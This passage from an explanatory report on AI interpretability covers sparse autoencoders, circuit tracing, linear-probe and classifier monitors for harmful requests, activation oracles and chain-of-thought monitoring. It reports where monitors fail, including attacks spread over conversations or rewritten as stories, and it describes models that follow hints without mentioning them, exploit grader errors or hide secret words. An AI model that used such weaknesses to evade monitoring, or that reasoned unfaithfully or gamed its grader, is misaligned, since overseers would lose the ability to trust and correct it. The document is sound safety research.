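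Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks learned such arrangements without being designed to. A network with five concepts and two dimensions stored only the two most important concepts when all five were nearly always present. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that such regular shapes must appear if a trained network of this kind uses up its capacity.

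Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. A large network would have room to represent many more features than it has dimensions, because the number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, researchers need to recover the concepts from the overlapping patterns without knowing in advance what the concepts are. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with a second, much wider network. Its encoder turns the model's activations x into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

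fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction, like a row of the table above. Training adjusts the encoder's weights eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of features, with weight λ. Including the length ‖dᵢ‖ stops the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

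In the pentagon example, an autoencoder could rebuild the activations 0.31 and 0.95 from poetry at strength 1, or from Texas and tax at strength 1.62 each. The penalty is λ × 1 for poetry alone and λ × 3.24 for the combination, so training favours poetry. The autoencoder would therefore make the same mistake as the network and identify the text about Texan taxes as poetry. With thousands of neurons, the patterns overlap much less, so such mistakes should be rarer.

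In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or part of a word), and these reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

Amodei's figure of over 30 million features comes from the largest autoencoder. But 65% of its features were "dead", meaning they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million, so if Amodei's guess of a billion or more concepts is right, Anthropic had found at most about 1% of them rather than 3%.

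Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text in several languages and in pictures. To check such labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 examples per feature fitted the description. Researchers can also check a label by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour. Amodei recounts that when Anthropic amplified the bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

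These checks support a feature's label when the feature is strongly active, but much less when it is weakly active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the bridge feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had found that its weaker activations included other bridges and tourist attractions. An auditor using a "lying" feature to check whether a model was lying would face the same difficulty. A more basic problem is that the feature could be active when the model was not lying, since a model needs the concept of a lie to summarise a detective story. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the mere existence of such features.

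### From features to circuits

A list of active features does not show how one feature leads to another, so researchers need a readable substitute for the model's calculation. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and usually a block of neurons, which processes each token separately. A transcoder receives what enters a block of neurons and learns to predict what comes out, using only a few active features at a time.

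Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the block in its own layer and to every later one:

predicted output of block ℓ = Σ over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W(ℓ′→ℓ) × a(ℓ′)

Here a(ℓ′) is the list of feature strengths at layer ℓ′, and W(ℓ′→ℓ) determines what those features add to block ℓ. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that the cross-layer transcoder has an advantage because separate transcoders for each layer tend to rediscover the same concept. For one prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in a single layer.

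The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add back whatever it got wrong, as unexplained "error nodes". They also hold attention fixed at the values it took in the original model. With these corrections the replacement produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the direct influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

influence = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

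If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.4, the "Texas" feature contributes 0.8 to the "say Austin" feature. The full set of these influences is an attribution graph. Even a short prompt's graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes the weak ones. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains a fifth less of the model's behaviour.

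*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have worked this out in two steps or memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

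The graph describes the replacement model, and the original might work differently, so Lindsey and colleagues changed the original model's activations. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain.

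Other interventions have produced less consistent results. Ameisen and colleagues found that the model used one path to compute the last digit of 36 + 59 and others to estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model output 91.

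Interventions are also a weaker check than they look. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. The procedure fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer agrees with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's answers, such as the one from Austin to Sacramento, the most important evidence.

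### How often circuit tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases and said that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement more formally on a small research model with 18 layers. Without the corrections for each prompt, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in half the cases. The test excluded the easiest prompts by using only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

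In one test, the graphs predicted the effect of removing a feature well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between the feature's influence on a later feature in the graph and the measured effect of removing it. But when the researchers changed activations in both the original model and the corrected replacement, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later and then diverged. Explanations of a few neighbouring steps are therefore more trustworthy than explanations that span the whole model.

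Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up experiments. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. The written reasoning of modern models runs to thousands of words.

The method fails on some prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, the graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error nodes, so the researchers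 could not trace why the model refused. This is a serious gap for safety work, since people who attack models often use unusual text.

Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. This problem tends to get worse as the dictionary, the set of features an autoencoder learns, gets larger. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and others. A specific feature can also take over part of a general one, so that the general feature covers something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Researchers deal with this by grouping related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and may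 lead them to see the story they expect.

Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled several of the features a model uses for addition. For example, they thought one feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was only for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They caught these mistakes by checking exactly when each feature was active, which was possible because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Similar mistakes about refusal features would be much harder to catch, because nobody can list every request a model might refuse.

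### Later improvements

The Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, is one improvement that targets overly narrow features. It is trained to reconstruct the activations from a small set of features alone, and also from larger sets that include those features. This encourages the small set to keep representing general concepts, while the additional features represent details.

Google DeepMind used this technique in Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of tools for its Gemma 3 models. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the collection covers every layer of ten models, including base and chat versions, with 270 million to 27 billion weights. Most of the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and some have up to a million. The company said the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion weights, according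 to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*.

The dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 are all much smaller than Anthropic's largest, which has 34 million features, but outsiders can inspect the Gemma 3 models as well as the tools. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Sonnet's weights private, did not disclose the model's size and left the units off some of its charts. Google DeepMind provided cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest sizes of Gemma 3. For the larger sizes, researchers have to use single-layer transcoders, which produce more repetitive graphs.

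Anthropic has also shared its circuit-tracing method. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers another library, intended to make cross-layer transcoders practical at larger scale. Birardi and Paulo's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the interpretation of graphs, to reduce the hours spent reading them.

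### Worse than a simple probe

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than existing tools at a useful task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights. Some of the requests were disguised by jailbreaks. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to find synonyms for words in a dangerous question.

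The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. The researchers had expected autoencoders to have an advantage there, because a probe can pick up any accidental pattern in its training data, while a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do so. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

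Smith and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. This probe also did significantly worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent. The finding is more credible because Google DeepMind had built and published the autoencoders it was criticising. The team gave basic research on autoencoders lower priority, and later released Gemma Scope 2 in the hope that others would find it useful.

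Other groups reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested autoencoder features across many classification tasks. The features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but on average they did worse than a simple formula applied directly to the activations. Adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent gain. Smith and colleagues also cite negative results on removing knowledge from a model, from Farrell and colleagues, and on steering, from Wu and colleagues, who developed the AxBench benchmark.

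A more basic doubt is whether the features are the model's own concepts. Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known ones. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth did better, and artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that matter. Still, low reconstruction error, which developers often use to measure progress, is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right concepts.

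Another known failure that Barez and colleagues list is that features can change between training runs. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting weights may divide its activations into different concepts. One auditor might then find a feature for flattering the user while another does not. An auditor should at least repeat the autoencoder training before concluding that a model lacks a concept.

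### Finding what nobody was looking for

The comparison with probes is limited because someone has to think of harmful requests as a category and collect labelled examples before training a probe, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without labels. Smith and colleagues also note that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. If so, the autoencoder could be working as intended, and the probe could be succeeding by combining many concepts.

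Lindsey and colleagues similarly defend circuit tracing by arguing that coming up with a hypothesis will often be the hardest part, although researchers may then be able to test it with something as simple as a probe. Their best example is a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line, though the researchers had expected it to choose its rhyme only at the end of that line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the final word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

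A probe could probably have detected the planned word, but researchers who expected the model to improvise would have had little reason to train one for that position. The case is evidence that using the method can correct researchers' assumptions, though the researchers selected the case themselves. They acknowledge that they did not register their predictions beforehand or run a blind comparison with other methods.

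Smith and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for exploring mysterious failures. Autoencoder features revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts in their own training data differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected this before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simple methods could also expose faulty data and accidental patterns. The claim that autoencoders are better for discovery is plausible, but it needs a fair test against simpler methods, like the one in which autoencoders did worse at detection.

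Few of the critics reject the approach outright. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a commentary by the team that wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, says that some future version might help people understand and control models, and that it is reasonable to keep working on one. Smith and colleagues are more pessimistic and suspect that the field has invested too much in the technique. Lindsey and colleagues call circuit tracing a stepping stone and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term way to describe a model.

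## Can a model's internal states be monitored or put into words?

With little computation, developers can monitor a model's internal states for a property they have chosen in advance, and Google and Anthropic both use such monitors to protect commercial models. A newer technique describes those states in words. It can reveal things nobody thought to ask about, but the descriptions contain both true and made-up claims, and there is no reliable way to tell them apart.

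### How a linear probe works

The usual monitor is a linear probe, the method that beat sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's comparison. To build one, a developer collects requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, runs each through the language model and records the activations at one layer. Training then finds a weight for each activation, so that the total comes out high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones:

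score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The formula that turned the bank's total into a risk of default also turns this score into a probability. The monitor raises an alarm if the probability exceeds a threshold the developer sets. Suppose a model had only two activations, with weights of 3 and −2, and b was −1. A request that produced activations of 0.9 and 0.2 would score 1.3, which converts to a probability of 79%, so a monitor with a threshold of 50% would flag it. Real models have thousands of activations for each token, and the simplest probes average the scores of all the tokens.

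A probe adds little computation because the language model already computes its activations, and the probe only takes a weighted sum of them. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

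A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might detect from a chatbot's activations that a customer is a woman, even though her sex did not affect the chatbot's refusal to give her a refund. To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher would have to intervene on the activations, as in circuit tracing. Barez and colleagues urge similar care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. The distinction matters a great deal for explaining a reply but hardly matters for a filter, because a request for malicious software is dangerous whether or not the model's reply depends on recognising the danger.

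### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. This is what happens to a million requests:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only about 1% of the probe's alarms are correct. Although the probe is accurate, harmless requests are so common that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber all the harmful ones. A company that refused every flagged request would refuse about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one.

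The same probe works well as a first filter. It reduces a million requests to about 10,000 and misses only one harmful request, so the company can afford to run a slower, more expensive classifier on those 10,000. If the second classifier had the same error rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, it would flag 98 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so about half of the final alarms would be correct. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because both classifiers will get some of the same requests wrong.

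### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they set the detection threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. They were more tolerant of false alarms on legitimate security questions, such as how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

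The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on other kinds of prompt, including some that contained whole codebases and ran to about a million tokens. The table compares a plain linear probe, the improved probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when instructed to classify the prompts.

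| Error | Linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

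The linear probe missed nearly all the attacks in long prompts because it averages over tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and 999,900 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack. A probe that relies on the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but the longer a harmless prompt is, the more likely some of its tokens are to score high by chance. One such probe caught every attack in the long prompts but also wrongly flagged 82% of the long harmless ones. As a compromise, the improved probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

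Kramár and colleagues say their best probes outperform language models, but in their detailed results Flash has a slightly lower overall error than the selected probe (2.0% against 2.6%). The uncertainty is wide enough that the probe could be the more accurate of the two. The probe's clear advantage is its cost, which is more than 10,000 times lower.

Combining the probe with Flash worked best. The system uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends uncertain cases to Flash. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, it made fewer errors than either method alone. At another setting, it outperformed Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

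Google has since deployed probes to detect cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets and may not match those on live traffic. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Anthropic's two-stage filter

Anthropic's earlier filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers to check what users asked and what the model replied. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

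In the newer system, a linear probe monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system blocks it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the outputs of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which makes the combination more useful.

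Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge every token as it appears. If two exchanges began with the same harmless chemistry question and only one became dangerous, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to errors at the tokens with the highest scores, so that the probe could treat the opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single high score would not block a reply.

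In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, recording its verdicts on real traffic without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe passed on would have been refused. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at least four out of five refusals would be wrong.

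The system needs only 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous generation needed. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker. Hired attackers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, but no single trick that extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions. An intermediate version without a probe had five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find one or two, so finding one does not show that the probe made the system safer.

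OpenAI also uses a two-tier filter. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the first tier as a fast classifier that determines whether the content is related to biology. The description leaves open whether the classifier uses the model's activations.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is more flexible than a probe, because it is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the models they wanted to examine. The program records activations v from the target model and adds them to the oracle's own activations h, at a placeholder in the question:

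h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, so the added signal is as strong as the oracle's own signal. The question is in plain English. The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. In these examples, it answered questions about the target's instructions, classified texts, or predicted the words just before or after the activations.

One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On three of four auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only questioned the model.

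In a harder test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people, then gave the oracle the activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Oracles for the three models with public weights got about 14% of the personal details right, compared with 5% without oracle training. The models themselves answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly.

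Oracles often answer confidently when they are guessing, because nothing in their training teaches them to express uncertainty. They can also succeed for the wrong reason. If an auditor asks why a chatbot refused a refund for a broken kettle, the oracle might recover the words "broken kettle" from the activations and invent a plausible reason, as anyone could after reading the conversation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to this kind of paraphrase. It also found that answers were often too vague to prove wrong, and that oracles invented details when asked for specifics.

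Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They ask the oracle the same question ten times and accept an answer only if at least eight replies agree. In their secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Answers met the eight-reply rule in only 19.4% of cases, but 94.3% of those answers were right. They also improved the training, but even oracles with extra training on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat linear probes. A developer who already knows what to look for should therefore use a probe.

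### From activations to text and back

A natural language autoencoder describes activations without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced Anthropic's version in May. It consists of two language models, both built from copies of the target. The first, the verbaliser, turns the activations h at one token into a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activations. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a few paragraphs of English replace the list of features. Training minimises the average of

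‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by trial and error: it writes descriptions, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that lead to good reconstructions.

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text. After this, the reconstructions captured 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and full training raised this to 60–80%.

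This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

In a stronger test, the researchers edited the description to see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line ending in "grab it" from Anthropic's earlier study of rhyme, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most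 often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, but this is evidence that the description had captured something the model used.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a model organism, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit known errors in the automated system that graded it. AI agents given a natural language autoencoder could identify this cause of the model's quirks without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The choice of layer was crucial, because the output of natural language autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned the quirks but never the grading system behind them.

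Evaluation awareness is harder to check, since nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers instead steered the model towards or away from this belief and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The frequency with which the descriptions mentioned testing rose or fell broadly as expected. This supports using the method to compare two tests, but flagging 20% of conversations does not mean the model is 20% sure it is being tested.

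### How much of the text is invented

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, one description named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

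Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstructing activations well from a text shows only that the text is enough to identify them, not that it describes them correctly. Similarly, a visitor can find the right person from the description "the tall man from Accounts" even if he works in Payroll.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested one publicly released autoencoder, using its own reconstructor to compare descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the original description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original above a copy with one claim made false 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this second result is compatible with guessing. The altered claims were all about the conversation, which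 an auditor can read. Denamganaï did not test claims about what the model intends, which are harder to check.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to reduce invented content by first reconstructing the source text from the activations, then having a separate model answer questions about it. This method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the strongest alternative, and up to 9.3 points more of the detail. An auditor can inspect the reconstructed text, but will often already have the original.

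In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training that rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This stage made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but the descriptions became vague when they applied the reward throughout a long training run. The judge could only reward or penalise claims it could verify, so the improvement may not extend to claims about the model's reasoning.

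Bazzani and Mossing also found that, as training continued, reconstruction scores kept improving but the descriptions became less informative about the technique a model was using on a maths problem and the period in which a book was written.

The method also requires a lot of computation. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so describing a conversation of 10,000 tokens would take about 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer conversations impractical. Averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens reduces the computation, but it can dilute a brief signal, as it did with Google's linear probe. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the descriptions revealed a secret word less often when the average covered more tokens.

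Auditors often most want to know why a model did something. Bazzani and Mossing gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked by a black square, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed, then tested whether the description of the model's activations had revealed the square's influence. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, even an accurate description of a chatbot's activations might not tell a customer whether she would have got the refund with a receipt.

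## Can a model's written reasoning be taken as its explanation?

A model's written reasoning can leave out whatever decided its answer, so it isn't safe to treat it as a full explanation. It still often reveals misbehaviour, especially when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its steps. Written reasoning became a weaker safeguard in 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned out to need much less of it than earlier models.

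The chain of thought is easier to use than a probe or a description of activations because it is in ordinary language. A company can have a second language model read it and flag problems, which is called chain-of-thought monitoring. Many researchers go further and treat the text as a form of interpretability. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) disputes this. It found the claim in 25% of the papers it surveyed on average, including 16 of 42 on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

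Suppose a chatbot refuses to refund a broken kettle, after writing in its chain of thought that the customer bought it 40 days ago and that the limit is 30 days. The customer wants to know whether the date was really the reason for the refusal, which is a question about faithfulness. The company may only want to know whether the chatbot is misbehaving, for instance by making up time limits to close cases quickly. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how accurately a monitor can predict a property like this from what it reads.

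A model's written reasoning can be faithful or monitorable without being both. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text is incomplete, but any monitor that knows this fact can follow it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by the same OpenAI team, gives the hypothetical example of a faithful account in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) concludes that evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

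Tests of faithfulness are indirect here too. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a second model, which reads the answer and reasoning for one case and predicts the first model's answer to a slightly different case. If the refund chatbot's reasoning is faithful, a reader should be able to predict from it that the chatbot would approve the refund after 20 days.

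### Hints that models don't mention

In a more common test, researchers add a hint to the question. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one option to reasoning models, which are trained to write out their thinking before they answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Other hints were answers placed in what looked like the question's metadata, or in the code that would supposedly grade the reply. If the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers inferred that the model had used it, and they counted the reasoning as faithful only if it mentioned the hint. The models often did not mention it.

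The evaluation organisation METR repeated a version of this test from Anthropic's system cards. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* reports the same result for Claude Sonnet 3.7, within the margin of error, but finds a flaw in the method. A model choosing from only a few options can pick the hinted answer by guessing, so some of the models that did not mention the hint may never have used it.

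Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them, some much more often than others. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot tested 11 models on questions that each could usually answer, adding a hint that pointed to a wrong option. Dhoot measured how often a model took the hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same wrong option with no hint. The difference was 38 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3 for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. When a model had to do a calculation to work out the hint's meaning, the difference was at most 5 points for any of the 11.

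*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. A network's computation may not break down into a neat series of steps, so any account in words will omit some of it. This is a fair defence of the model, but the customer with the kettle will still draw the wrong conclusion if the chatbot refused her because of something its reasoning omits.

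Unfaithful reasoning seems to be less frequent without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) still found it on ordinary prompts, at relatively low rates.

### Why hard tasks are different

The main argument for trusting the chain of thought is based on how transformers work. While a model computes one token, information moves only forward through a fixed number of layers. If each layer could do one step of a calculation, a model with 60 layers could do at most 60 steps in sequence before producing a token. For a calculation of 200 steps, it would have to write at least three intermediate results and read them back, so the text serves as its working memory.

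*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's need to think out loud from its propensity to do so when it doesn't have to. Necessity is the stronger safeguard, because a change in training can remove a propensity. Even necessity guarantees only that the information is somewhere in the text, not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect that people usually can, because models learn from human writing and by default use words in the ordinary way.

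METR tested the argument with 131 clues of varying difficulty. The maths problems had whole-number answers instead of multiple-choice options, and the model had failed all ten attempts at each problem without a clue, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues gave the answer outright. Others required work, such as counting the characters in a line of Latin and adding 4,002. Among 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly hid what the model was doing.

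That result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. The reasoning passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. A model that wrote out the calculation 7 + 8 × 2 would pass even if it said the numbers came from a dream. Under a stricter test, the models did not reliably disclose that they had used a clue, even when the clues were hard. METR also had to write an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues consistently, and that prompt may have made them more likely to disclose it.

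Monitoring worked well even when the model did not admit to using a clue. A language model that saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that relied on a clue. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions, so where misbehaviour is rare, most of its alarms would be false, as with a probe.

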